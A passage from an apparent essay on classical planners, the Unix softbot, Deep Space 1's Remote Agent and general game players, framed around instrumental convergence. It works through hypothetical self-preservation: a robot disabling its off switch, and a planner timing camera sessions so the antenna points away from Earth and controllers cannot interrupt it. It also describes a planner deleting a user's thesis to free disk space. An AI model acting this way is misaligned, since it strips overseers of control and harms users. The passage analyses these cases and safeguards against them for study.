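Richter and Westphal's example is a box that has to travel from one city to another. Trucks drive only within a city, so the box has to go by plane, and to get on a plane it has to be at the airport. "The box is at the airport" and "the box is in the plane" are therefore landmarks. If there are two planes, the box could take either, so being in a particular plane is not a landmark. "The box is in plane 1 or plane 2" still is, and Richter and Westphal call it a disjunctive landmark.

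Planners can find many landmarks automatically. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a method that works backwards from the goal. If fact B is a landmark and every action that could make B true has fact A as a precondition, then A is a candidate. To test A, the program removes every action that makes A true. If the relaxed problem no longer has a solution, A is a landmark. This test can miss landmarks, but it never gives a false positive, because anything impossible in the relaxed problem is also impossible in the real one.

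Segovia-Aguas and colleagues describe a case very similar to the robot's. An agent is in a corridor with a lock at one end and a key at the other. The goal specifies only that the lock is open, but the program infers that the agent must hold the key at some point.

Landmarks also have an order, which LAMA's designers define in several ways:

- *Natural*: one landmark is true at some time before the other. The robot holds the key some time before the lamp is on.
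- *Necessary*: one landmark is true in the step immediately before the other becomes true, every time that happens. The robot is holding the key just before the door opens.
- *Greedy-necessary*: the same, but only for the first time the later landmark becomes true. A box may have to reach the airport by truck the first time, even though a plane could bring it back there later.
- *Reasonable*: a plan could ignore the order but would waste effort. A driver could take an empty truck to the airport, go back for the box and then drive to the airport again.

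LAMA looks for natural and greedy-necessary orderings, since programs can often find many more landmarks this way than by looking only for necessary orderings. It counts the landmarks the plan still has to reach, including any that the orderings show it must reach again, and prefers states with low counts. It keeps separate queues of states for this heuristic and for its version of FF's heuristic, and alternates between them. It gives extra priority to actions that either heuristic identifies as promising, especially after a step that has made progress.

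Dividing a problem at its landmarks can greatly reduce search. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) compares a search that must look d steps ahead, with b choices at each step, to one that passes through k evenly spaced landmarks. In the best case, the work falls from roughly b^d to k × b^(d/k). With three choices at each step and a goal twelve steps away, four landmarks reduce the number of sequences from 531,441 to 108.

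In other cases, heading straight for the next landmark is a mistake, because even a step that every plan requires can be harmful at the wrong time. A robot told to turn on the lamp and water the plant would trap itself by getting the key and entering the study first if the study door locked behind it and could not be opened from inside. Chan and colleagues extend landmarks to actions with uncertain results, and their program weighs progress toward the next landmark against progress toward the final goal. It did significantly better than the same search without landmarks in five of six test domains, but the best weighting differed from problem to problem.

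### What the four goals have in common

For the robot in the hall, "holding the key", "the door is open" and "the robot is in the study" are landmarks for the goals involving the lamp, the window and the cat, but not for the one involving the plant. The first steps toward those three goals are therefore the same, although none of the four goals mentions a key or a door.

That is a small, harmless form of instrumental convergence. Being a landmark is a stricter condition than Bostrom's, since he requires only that a means be useful for many goals, while a landmark must be necessary. A trolley that saved the robot a few trips would be useful but not a landmark.

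The pattern also fits the prediction drawn from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. Opening the door leads to more of the outcomes that the owner might want, so more of the goals require it. If the owner moved the plant into the study, all four goals would require opening the door. The robot also leaves the door open afterwards, a side effect that none of the goals rules out.

As in the parcel robot's original model, no fact describes the robot's power supply or the planner, so neither can appear in a landmark for any of the 8,191 goals, however fast the planner is.

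Richter and Westphal designed LAMA to find any plan as quickly as it can, then use the remaining time to look for better ones. They chose this method because they knew that the 2008 competition would end each planner's run on a problem after 30 minutes. LAMA's behaviour looks like an intelligent response to that limit, although LAMA could not have planned around it, since the planning problems it received described trucks and elevators and did not mention a time limit.

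### Adding a switch-off to the model

Now suppose a timer will switch the robot off after a certain number of actions, and the robot can reach the switch from the hall and disable it. In basic STRIPS nothing happens unless an action causes it, so the designers have to build the countdown into the actions. They add the facts "power for three more actions", "power for two more actions" and so on. Each action deletes the current fact and adds the next. When the count reaches zero, no action is possible. They also add an action that makes the fact "the switch is disabled" true. Once it is true, every action is possible whatever the count.

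Whether a goal now requires the robot to disable the switch depends on how long its shortest plan is:

| Goal | Actions needed | Power for 1 action | Power for 3 actions | Power for 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant is watered | 2 | disable | leave alone | leave alone |
| The lamp is on | 4 | disable | disable | leave alone |
| The window is shut | 5 | disable | disable | leave alone |
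| The cat is fed | 6 | disable | disable | disable |

"The switch is disabled" is a landmark for every goal that takes longer than the time left. If the robot has power for only one action, it is a landmark for all four goals, more than share the key, but if the robot has power for six, it is a landmark for none. As with the parcel robot, disabling the switch follows from the model and the goal, just as fetching the key does.

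However, a planner can miss a necessary step. The countdown works by deletion, and the relaxed problem ignores deletions, so "power for three more actions" stays true and the robot never runs out of power. FF's heuristic therefore doesn't count disabling the switch as progress. The landmark-finding method described by Pereira and colleagues also misses this step, because the relaxed problem has a solution without it.

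The search still uses the real actions. With power for three actions, a planner whose goal is to feed the cat will probably take the key, open the door and enter the study, while its estimate falls from six to three. It then finds that no action is possible, so it goes back and tries other states, eventually including one where the robot disables the switch while still in the hall. This takes almost no time in a model this small. In a very large one, the planner could run out of time or memory before it found that step, even though every successful plan contains it. Omohundro's argument tends to assume that a capable system will recognize the need for such steps, but this kind of heuristic misses the need to disable the switch, so the planner discovers it only through search.

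Designers might try to keep the robot from disabling the switch by assigning that action a high cost. LAMA accepts a cost for each action and looks for plans with a low total cost. If disabling the switch costs 1,000 and every other action costs 1, the lowest-cost plan for feeding the cat has a total cost of 1,006, and it is still valid. Costs affect which plan LAMA chooses, but they can't make it choose a sequence of actions that fails to reach the goal, because such a sequence doesn't count as a plan.

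It is better to give the robot an alternative to disabling the switch. If it can also ask the caretaker to wait, an action with a cost of 5, the total cost of feeding the cat is only 11, and "the switch is disabled" is no longer a landmark. The new landmark is the disjunction "the switch is disabled or the caretaker has agreed to wait." Whether the robot preserves itself in an objectionable way depends on which actions the designers provide and what those actions cost.

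Removing the action that disables the switch also works, and the planner then reports that the robot can't feed the cat in time. Adding "the switch works" to the goal is less reliable, because the goal applies only to the final state. If the model includes an action that repairs the switch, the robot can disable the switch, feed the cat, then come back and repair it.

### Recognising a goal from shared landmarks

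Some researchers use landmarks in reverse, to infer an agent's goal from its actions. Shared landmarks make this harder. If three goals all require the key, seeing a robot pick it up doesn't help much in telling them apart.

Pereira and colleagues deal with this by giving each landmark a uniqueness value, which is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that have it as a landmark. A landmark of three goals, for example, is worth 1/3. To score a goal, their program adds up the values of the goal's landmarks that the agent has already reached and divides by the total for all of the goal's landmarks.

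Their worked example uses lettered blocks that a robot hand can stack to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start, D is on top of B and E is on top of A. An observer sees the hand lift E off A and put it on D. RED, the correct goal, then scores 3.66 out of 6.33, or 0.58, ahead of SAD at 0.44 and BED at 0.42.

The individual values are more relevant to instrumental convergence than the final scores. RED has ten landmarks. Four of them are also landmarks for both other words, partly because all three words need D at the bottom. Two more are shared only with BED, and the remaining four belong to RED alone. So six of the ten steps that RED requires are also steps toward another goal. Researchers designed this toy world without any thought of power or survival, and the shared landmarks are about which block is on which. Giving the same agent several goals in the same place normally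 produces this kind of overlap.

A uniqueness value is in effect an inverse measure of convergence. In the hall, the key has a value of 1/3. When the robot has power for one action, disabling the switch has a value of 1/4, the lowest possible with four goals, so anyone who sees the robot do it learns nothing about which goal it has. In this model, a robot that disables its off switch could just as well be about to water the plant, so the action isn't evidence of a sinister purpose, though people who see it might think it is.

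Pereira and colleagues tested their methods on 15 planning domains, including cases where some of the agent's actions were hidden from the observer. They report accuracy comparable to the best earlier methods and often higher, with much faster recognition. This is good evidence that landmarks help predict what agents in these domains will do. But the agents were following plans in known models with a short list of possible goals, which makes the task much easier than inferring a stranger's intentions.

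### Where planners generalise and where they fail

The planning competitions began in 1998. Organisers write the domains, entrants submit planners, and each planner has to handle all of the domains. Fast Downward, the system that LAMA extends, won in 2004, and SGPlan won in 2006. LAMA won by a large margin in 2008, which surprised its designers, who had seen only moderate gains from landmarks in earlier experiments.

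The 2008 competition rules rewarded plans with low total action costs, so LAMA's designers made both of its heuristics take costs into account. When they tested the parts separately, the version of FF's heuristic that considered costs did significantly worse than the one that ignored them, because searching for a low-cost plan often meant finding no plan in the time allowed. The other planners in the competition that considered costs did worse than the organisers' baseline, a version of FF that ignored them. In LAMA, landmarks made up for much of the damage.

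Corrêa and colleagues compared LAMA with DecStar, which won the Agile track of the 2023 competition, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the Satisficing track, where any valid plan counts as a solution. They generated 360 new problems from eight of the domains in the 2023 Learning track and gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table lists how many of the 45 problems in each domain the planners solved.

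| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| All eight | 204 | 227 | 234 |

These programs generalise in a strong sense. The same code handles elevators (Miconic), delivery trucks and stacks of blocks without any training on them. Some of the Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps. A limited ability to look ahead is therefore not what keeps planners harmless. (Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same problems as text, solved 245.)

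They also fail often. Even the best of the three solved fewer than half of the Sokoban problems, in which a worker can push boxes around a warehouse but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The relaxed problem is a poor guide to such dead ends because in it a box remains in every place it has been, so the worker can still push it to its target from any earlier place that allowed it. LAMA probably has trouble with Spanner for a similar reason. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, but in the relaxed problem one spanner can be reused indefinitely.

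A planner is unlikely to be fast on every problem. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest such problems take exponential time. A model with n facts can have up to 2^n states, so 100 facts allow more than 10^30. Some problems also require long plans, such as the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

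Pereira and colleagues point out that deciding whether a fact is a landmark, something no plan can avoid, is in general as hard as solving the whole problem, so planners settle for the landmarks they can find with little computation. This difficulty matters for the argument that capable systems will find the means that serve their goals, but it describes the worst case, and the competition results show that many large problems are much easier. It also gives little protection in the case people worry about, since a plan that involves covering a switch may be only a few steps long.

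### The person who writes the model

A planner begins with a complete model that someone else has written. It doesn't observe the world to add facts that the domain file left out, such as a switch in the room. The plan may fail when a robot carries it out if the file omits something important, and the planner will rely on anything false that the file includes.

Even small choices by the modeller can matter. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues search for one short program that solves a whole family of problems, rather than a plan for a single problem. For their corridor with the key and the lock, they found a 12-line program that works for three corridors of different lengths, with the agent starting in a different place in each. The agent walks to the far end, picks up the key, walks back and opens the lock. But the program relies on neighbouring cells having consecutive numbers, which the people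 who wrote the problems chose. It would have failed on the same corridors if they had numbered the cells at random.

In classical planning, widening the range of goals has not by itself led to a model of the planner and its off switch. GPS needed a programmer for each new kind of task, and LAMA needs someone to write a domain file. The competition domains cover a wide range of subjects, but each model contains only what its writers thought the task required, such as trucks, planes and boxes for a logistics problem. They had no reason to include the computer that runs the planner, because moving a box doesn't depend on it in the model, and the planner outputs its plan before any truck would move.

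An engineer who wants a robot to work all day has good reason to include its battery in the planner's model. The planner then treats the battery level as a fact like any other, and recharging becomes a landmark for every long job. Most people would call that good engineering, but the planner would treat an off switch in its model the same way.

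## Planners connected to real systems: the Unix softbot and Deep Space 1

LAMA only returns a plan, which someone else has to carry out. In the 1990s, two groups of American researchers built programs that executed their own plans. One program worked on ordinary Unix computers and the early internet, and the other controlled a NASA spacecraft.

### A planner that could type commands

Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and their students at the University of Washington called their program a softbot, short for "software robot". It controlled a Unix computer by issuing the kinds of commands a person would type, such as `ls` to list files and `rm` to delete them. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) described an early version called Rodney, whose model covered more than forty commands, each with preconditions and effects much as in STRIPS. A user could ask Rodney to display any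 new bulletin-board post containing the word "bicycle", or to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week.

A later version of the softbot also used internet services such as e-mail and file transfer. According to Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, the softbot accepted goals in a large part of first-order logic, which can express conditions like "every memo about the budget that isn't a draft". Few people want to write logic, so users filled in a form and the program translated it into logic.

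The main example is the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The softbot runs a command that lists everyone called Mitchell there, asks the user to choose if there are several, and then looks for that person's e-mail address. One directory service works only if the softbot already has a person's city or institution, so it may first search library databases for a report that lists the person's workplace. If it can't find a student's phone number, it looks for an office-mate's number, because its model includes a rule that office-mates share a phone. The softbot creates all these steps itself, just as the General Problem Solver sends the monkey to fetch the box. Many requests about people lead to the same steps.

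LAMA treats any fact missing from a state as false. The softbot couldn't do this, because no program can start with a list of every file on the internet. Its model allowed facts to be true, false or unknown, and distinguished commands that changed the world from those that only revealed something about it. Rodney would plan a little, run a command such as `ls`, and continue planning with the result. This is riskier than planning in memory, because a planner that reaches a dead end after running `rm` can't simply return to an earlier state.

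Etzioni and colleagues also noticed that a planner might meet a request to find something by creating it. Suppose Rodney has to find a file named "core-dump", the usual name for the file a crashed program leaves behind. It could satisfy the request by renaming the user's paper "core-dump". If the user then asked Rodney to delete the core dump, it would delete the paper. They therefore introduced a type of goal called "find-out", which Rodney should achieve without changing the fact it is looking for. Another type, "hands-off", forbids a plan from changing a given fact at all.

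Two items on their list of abilities for a complete softbot resemble Omohundro's drives. The softbot should operate continuously, which would make its designers deal with problems such as "surviving", and it should be able to log in to another machine, copy itself there and start running. They admitted that their existing softbots had only a small subset of the listed abilities. The designers came up with survival and self-copying, so the list is no evidence that a planner would arrive at them from a request about bicycles. But self-copying requires only ordinary actions. Unix users log in, copy files and start programs all day, so a model that covers Unix well enough to be useful already comes close to covering self-copying.

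### Deleting files to free the disk

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worried that the softbot, if told to bring disk use below 90%, might do so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape. Their other example is a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

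The planner may be working correctly in such cases. Etzioni and Weld note that their planner is sound, meaning that any plan it returns will achieve the goal if certain assumptions hold. But there may be many such plans, and their side effects can be very different.

Suppose a disk is 95% full. The user could bring it below 90% by compressing twelve old log files, or by deleting one folder that contains a half-finished thesis. A planner that looks for short plans will delete the thesis, because that takes one action instead of twelve.

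This harm doesn't depend on a drive for power or survival. The parcel robot covers the switch because a power cut would prevent the delivery. The planner deletes the thesis, which wouldn't interfere with anyone's plan, because it takes up space and the goal doesn't mention it. The planner would do the same if its model contained no off switch, no people and nothing worth acquiring.

### Constraints on what a plan may disturb

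Weld and Etzioni wanted users to be able to rule out certain kinds of damage once, for every future goal. They proposed a constraint called *dont-disturb*. This one protects files that have no backup:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f can be anything, so the condition is that f is on tape or is still a file. Let C be the condition, W₀ the world before the plan, and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way of filling in the variables in C:

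if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

The planner therefore has to check the condition after every action, but it has to avoid only new damage. If a file was already missing when the user made the request, the planner doesn't have to recover it. Because only new damage counts, a plan that does nothing satisfies every constraint, so the constraints can't contradict one another.

When the planner considers an action that might break a constraint, it has four possible responses:

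1. *Disavow.* If the harmful effect was already true at the start, the planner can use the action anyway.
2. *Confront.* If the action is harmful only under some condition, the planner adds the goal of making that condition false first.
3. *Evade.* If the constraint allows the effect in some circumstances, the planner adds the goal of bringing those circumstances about.
4. *Refuse.* The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

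The planner can't disavow the threat, because the thesis exists, or confront it, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the threat by copying the thesis to tape before deleting it, or it can refuse to delete the thesis and compress the log files instead. Copying and deleting takes two actions, so a planner that prefers short plans will still remove the thesis from the disk. The constraint guarantees only that the user can recover it, in this case from the tape.

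A weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan, and the user's goal takes priority over it. For example, the softbot may uncompress old mail to search it as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards, but it may leave a file uncompressed if the user's request can't be met otherwise. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, so the softbot should turn down a request that it can fulfil only by breaking that constraint.

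The difference matters for the household robot that had to feed the cat before its power ran out. A restore constraint on "the switch works" would let the robot disable the switch and repair it later, as would adding "the switch works" to the goal. Under dont-disturb("the switch works"), the switch has to work after every action, so no plan can include disabling it. A designer can therefore block one form of self-preservation with a single line, provided the model represents the switch.

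The checks are also fast, because the time for each one grows only with the number of effects the action has and the length of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner knows everything relevant about the initial state, that nobody else changes the world, and that every action has predictable results. The softbot's world did not fit these assumptions. In their internet article, they called the safety ideas preliminary and said they had not implemented them.

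Users would also have to think of what to protect. Someone who forgets to mention unsent e-mail gets no protection for it, so constraints can be incomplete just as goals can. Still, writing one rule about files is much easier than remembering to mention them in every request.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studied a stricter version, in which a condition must stay false throughout the plan. The planner learns during search which states make the forbidden condition unavoidable. This often works better than rejecting a state only once the condition is true.

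Weld and Etzioni also considered making the softbot "vigilant", so that it would stop people from harming themselves. Computers already do this in a small way when they prompt you to confirm that you want to delete all your files. Vigilance is the only safeguard on their list that sets the program against its user. They guessed that people would find it extremely annoying, and warned that a vigilant agent might neglect useful work to watch for dangers.

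### Side effects on other people's plans

Almost three decades later, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) proposed ways to avoid harm without a list of protected facts. The simplest is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those the goal requires. But this treats all changes alike, so breaking a vase counts the same as moving a chair.

Their other measures cover the plan's effects on other agents. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could reach some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, though a different way may exist.

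In one of their test problems, a robot truck has to drive to a factory, but it leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon wants to wash its hands in a fountain, and neither can cross oil. The direct route blocks all three of the animals' goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it takes a different route and cleans up some of the oil, it blocks only one goal. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by its original path.

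An ordinary planner can find such routes if one rewrites the problem so that the planner first reaches the truck's goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then acts as each animal in turn and tries to reach that animal's goal from the saved state. Giving up on a goal adds a penalty, so the complete plan with the lowest total penalty is one in which the truck leaves as many of the animals' goals as possible within reach.

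Four of the twelve test problems show how the methods differ. In the Floortile problems, robots paint tiles that they can't cross afterwards, and the Storage problem involves moving crates.

| Problem | Ordinary plan: extra facts changed | Ordinary plan: goals blocked | Fewest-changes plan: extra facts changed | Fewest-changes plan: goals blocked | Goal-preserving plan: goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
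| Wildlife | 17 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Floortile A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Floortile C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage C | 14 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In Floortile A, the plan with fewer changes did more harm than the ordinary plan, because it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. Counting changes is therefore a poor substitute for checking whom they affect. The goal-preserving plans blocked no goals in eleven of the twelve problems, but finding them took a lot of computation. Even on a very small map, the wildlife problem took 38 seconds with the goal-preserving method, compared with half a second with ordinary planning.

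The measure resembles the definitions of power in the theorems, except that it counts the options a plan leaves to others. Some earlier methods, including one by Turner, Tadepalli and a colleague, had an agent preserve its own ability to do well at various goals, hoping this would also keep it from damaging its surroundings. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can, without limiting itself, put something on a shelf too high for a shorter robot to reach.

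Their method could also protect an off switch, if a designer listed "the robot is off" among the owner's possible goals. But it checks which goals are reachable only when the plan is finished, so it leaves the same loophole as restore. It also minimises the number of blocked goals without forbidding the planner to block any of them, so if feeding the cat required leaving the switch broken, the planner would still break it. The older dont-disturb constraint is better for this purpose.

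All these methods require a model that includes the relevant facts. Klassen and colleagues suggest that planning researchers overlooked side effects because people usually write a model by hand for one kind of task, often without the symbols needed to represent damage. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planners.

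A narrow model prevents some dangers, but not accidental side effects. A robot can't plan to cover an off switch that its model omits, but it can still knock over a vase that the model omits. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider such gaps inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, and they expect some of the resulting side effects to be undesirable. Adding the vase to the model would let the planner avoid it, but a designer who keeps adding facts for safety may eventually add the off switch, and the robot could then plan to cover it.

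### Remote Agent and its goals

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including Remote Agent, a program that took control of the spacecraft for short periods in May 1999. Operators normally send a spacecraft long sequences of timed commands, which they check carefully in advance. With Remote Agent, they could send goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists the only two goals in the experiment's mission profile: work out the spacecraft's orbit for one hour every day, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

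Remote Agent had three main parts:

- The *planner* turned goals into a schedule of activities. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities for the spacecraft to carry out, and took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on the spacecraft's slow processor.
- The *executive* broke each activity into commands, sent them and monitored the results.
- The *diagnosis module* compared sensor readings with the readings its model predicted. If they disagreed, it inferred the most likely fault and suggested a repair.

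The spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner got a list of which ones to use from the navigation software. It then scheduled a turn to point the camera at each asteroid and kept the engine off while the camera was taking pictures. The executive broke "take navigation images" into individual camera commands and checked that the camera stayed on. If the camera went off, the diagnosis module's proposed repair might be to resend the command. If every repair failed, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requested a new plan that didn't rely on the broken part.

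If an activity needed a switch to be on, the executive also turned it back on whenever it went off during the activity. Engineers deliberately programmed this behavior, which looks a little like resistance to shutdown, and it applied to particular devices, not to Remote Agent itself.

A separate program, written in another programming language, carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software. Controllers on Earth or the spacecraft's ordinary fault-protection software could disable Remote Agent completely by sending a single command through this program. Engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly sooner than the fault-protection software did. If Remote Agent failed to fix a problem in time, the fault-protection software would terminate it and take over.

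### Testing and flight

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that the team found and resolved over 800 bugs in six months of testing. Bernard and colleagues count 580 formal problem reports over two years, 233 of them about the planner. The totals differ at least partly because developers often fixed bugs without filing a report.

In most of the planner's late problems, it failed to find a plan in time. For example, the tests had assumed that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The spacecraft might need a new plan at any of 172,800 moments during the experiment, far too many to test. The team picked 25 times at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. They concluded that the planner would fail at only about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared a procedure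 in case it did.

Shortly before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 decided to leave the camera on because they were concerned about the thermal effects of switching it off. The team therefore simulated a fault, in which false readings throughout the main run would indicate that the camera's switch was stuck on, so that Remote Agent would plan around it. Remote Agent's model included the possibility of broken sensors but not of deliberately falsified readings.

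The main run began on 17 May. While the planner was generating its first plan, controllers saw its search follow a different path than it had in ground tests. They later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid goals differed from the one used in testing, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still found a correct plan. This is a small success for a goal-accepting system, since nobody had tested it on that exact set of goals.

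Around seven the next morning, controllers realised that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. Two processes inside the executive had each stopped to wait for a signal from the other, so the engine stayed on because of a deadlock, not because the program had thrust as a goal. The deadlock depended on tiny differences in timing and had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Controllers sent the executive low-level commands to find out more, then ended the run. By then, Remote Agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

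The team soon wrote a correction, but the managers decided not to send it because they thought it needed more testing. They did approve a new six-hour run, which the team had designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. The run took place on 21 May with the faulty code still on board. The deadlock didn't recur, but a message about the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. Remote Agent correctly stopped starting up the engine because it lacked confirmation, and it completed the remaining objectives.

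The failures were ordinary software faults. Nayak and colleagues took the deadlock as a strong reason to develop mathematical methods for verifying critical flight software. A stuck program can do serious damage on a spacecraft, but neither fault involved a plan that went beyond what the operators had asked for, and the software stopped when they ended the first run.

### What its models contained about people and interruption

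The record would be better evidence against power-seeking if Remote Agent had been able to plan for it. Bernard and colleagues list what each part of the program represented:

| Part | Main contents of its model | Operators and interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Camera, navigation, ion engine, direction, power use, its own next planning session | Operators could change goals and add scripted activities; no entry for the disabling command |
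| Executive | Activities, device states and ways to achieve them | Accepted direct commands from Earth; no entry for the disabling command |
| Diagnosis module | Switches, sensors, thrusters, data connections and their possible faults | Could request an abort if a fault was outside the experiment's scope |

The planner's model included the planner itself, as an activity that takes time. A plan could therefore reserve time for making the next plan, so that the next could begin when the first ended. The designers built in this modest form of staying in operation. They also gave the diagnosis module a way to request the end of the experiment, which is close to the opposite of self-preservation.

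Operators gave the planner a forecast of how much electrical power the solar panels would produce, and it had to keep total use below that amount. When power was short, it could schedule an instrument to be off so that something more important could run. It divided a fixed supply, and its plans had no way to take power from anyone else.

During the experiment, the spacecraft could point its main antenna at Earth or its camera at an asteroid, but not both. Nayak and colleagues mention that communication was impossible during the navigation pictures, so people on Earth couldn't have sent the disabling command then, although the onboard fault-protection software still could. The planner scheduled these periods because its goal required photographs, and the loss of contact was a side effect.

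With a richer model, the planner could have used the same activity to avoid being interrupted. Suppose its model had predicted that controllers would end the run at noon if they could reach the spacecraft, and that the engine needed to run until three to meet a thrust goal. Scheduling asteroid pictures at noon might then let the plan succeed by turning the antenna away from Earth. Operators reading the schedule would see a routine camera session. Remote Agent couldn't have chosen the plan for this reason, because its model didn't connect the antenna's direction with its own interruption.

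### Planners on later missions

NASA continued to use onboard planners. For more than a decade, its Earth Observing-1 satellite carried one called CASPER, which could change the observation schedule after other onboard software detected an event such as a volcanic eruption. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, has a planner that fits activities chosen by people on Earth into the time and energy available. If a drive finishes early, the rover can use the time saved.

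Perseverance's planner also schedules when the rover's main computer sleeps and wakes. While it is on, the computer uses energy that the rover needs for heating, driving and science. Scheduling its own computer's shutdown can therefore help a planner meet its many goals for the week, as long as its model predicts that the computer will wake again.

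## General game players in the Stanford competitions

A general game player receives the rules of an unfamiliar game at run time and has to play without human help, often against another program that is trying to beat it. These players can therefore test the claim, part of the power-seeking argument, that hindering other agents is useful for almost any goal. A spacecraft planner like Remote Agent, which had no opponent on Deep Space 1, can't test this.

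Most of the evidence comes from an annual competition that a group at Stanford University has organised since 2005. The aim is to build programs that play many different games skilfully when they know only the rules, as *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) explains. *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) reports that nine teams took part in the first contest, which had a $10,000 prize.

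### Rules, clocks and goal values

A program called the game manager starts each match by sending every player the rules, the player's role (such as white or black) and two time limits. The *start clock* sets how long the players have to study the rules before the first move, and the *play clock* sets how long they have for each move. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (Kowalski and Szykuła, 2020) mentions limits of 15 to 30 seconds for some games. Players usually sent their moves a few seconds early in case the network was slow.

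The planner LAMA had half an hour to produce a complete plan, whereas a game player has to commit to one move at a time, usually long before it can tell how the game will end.

A game has these parts:

- a finite set of states S, including one initial state and at least one terminal state, where the game ends;
- a fixed number of roles, 1 to n;
- for each role i, a finite set of actions Aᵢ and a rule that determines which of them are legal in each state;
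- an update function u: A₁ × … × Aₙ × S → S, which takes everyone's actions and the current state and returns the next state;
- for each role, a goal value from 0 to 100 in every terminal state.

This is close to the planning model Σ = (S, A, γ), except that the next state depends on what all the players do. Every player acts at every step, so in a turn-based game the waiting player submits an action that changes nothing.

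The organisers write the rules in the Game Description Language, or GDL. Here are four rules for tic-tac-toe:

```
(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?column))
    (true (square ?row ?column empty))
    (true (turn ?player)))

(<= (next (square ?row ?column x))
    (does crosses (mark ?row ?column)))

(<= (goal crosses 100) (line x))

(<= terminal (line x))
```

The arrow means "if", and words that begin with a question mark are variables. A player may mark a square if the square is empty and it is that player's turn. A square contains an x in the next state if crosses has just marked it. A line of x's ends the game and gives crosses a score of 100. Other rules define a line, set up the empty board and give each player 50 for a draw. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines of GDL, while chess can take several hundred.

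GDL has no built-in notion of a board, a piece or even a number. In the competition, the organisers also scrambled all the names that weren't part of the language, so a player might receive nonsense words in place of "row" and "square". It had to work out that some facts describe a grid.

The goal is part of the rules, so one can change it without changing the player. If the goal values for winning and losing in tic-tac-toe are swapped, crosses has to avoid making a line, and the same program will play that game. As with planners, the goal must be one the model can express. A GDL player can pursue any scoring of the final positions, but not more time on the clock, because the clock isn't part of the rules of tic-tac-toe.

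### Your options and your rival's

A computer can search all of tic-tac-toe, which has about 5,000 states, but not chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰. The early general game players therefore looked a few moves ahead, assumed their opponents would make the most damaging replies, and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

A chess programmer can supply the estimate of how good a position is, for example by making a queen worth nine pawns. Programmers of general game players don't know whether the next game will have pieces at all, so the early ones needed signs of a good position that would make sense in an unfamiliar game. Genesereth and Björnsson list mobility (the number of legal moves a player has), inverse mobility (limiting the opponents' freedom), and similarity to a winning position.

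The lecture slides *Heuristic Search*, from a course on general game playing, attribute "arguable merit across all games" to such measures. They define mobility as

mobility = 100 × (legal actions now) / (all actions the role could ever take)

and "focus" as 100 minus mobility. The advice that follows is that it is often better to "restrict opponents' moves while keeping one's own options open".

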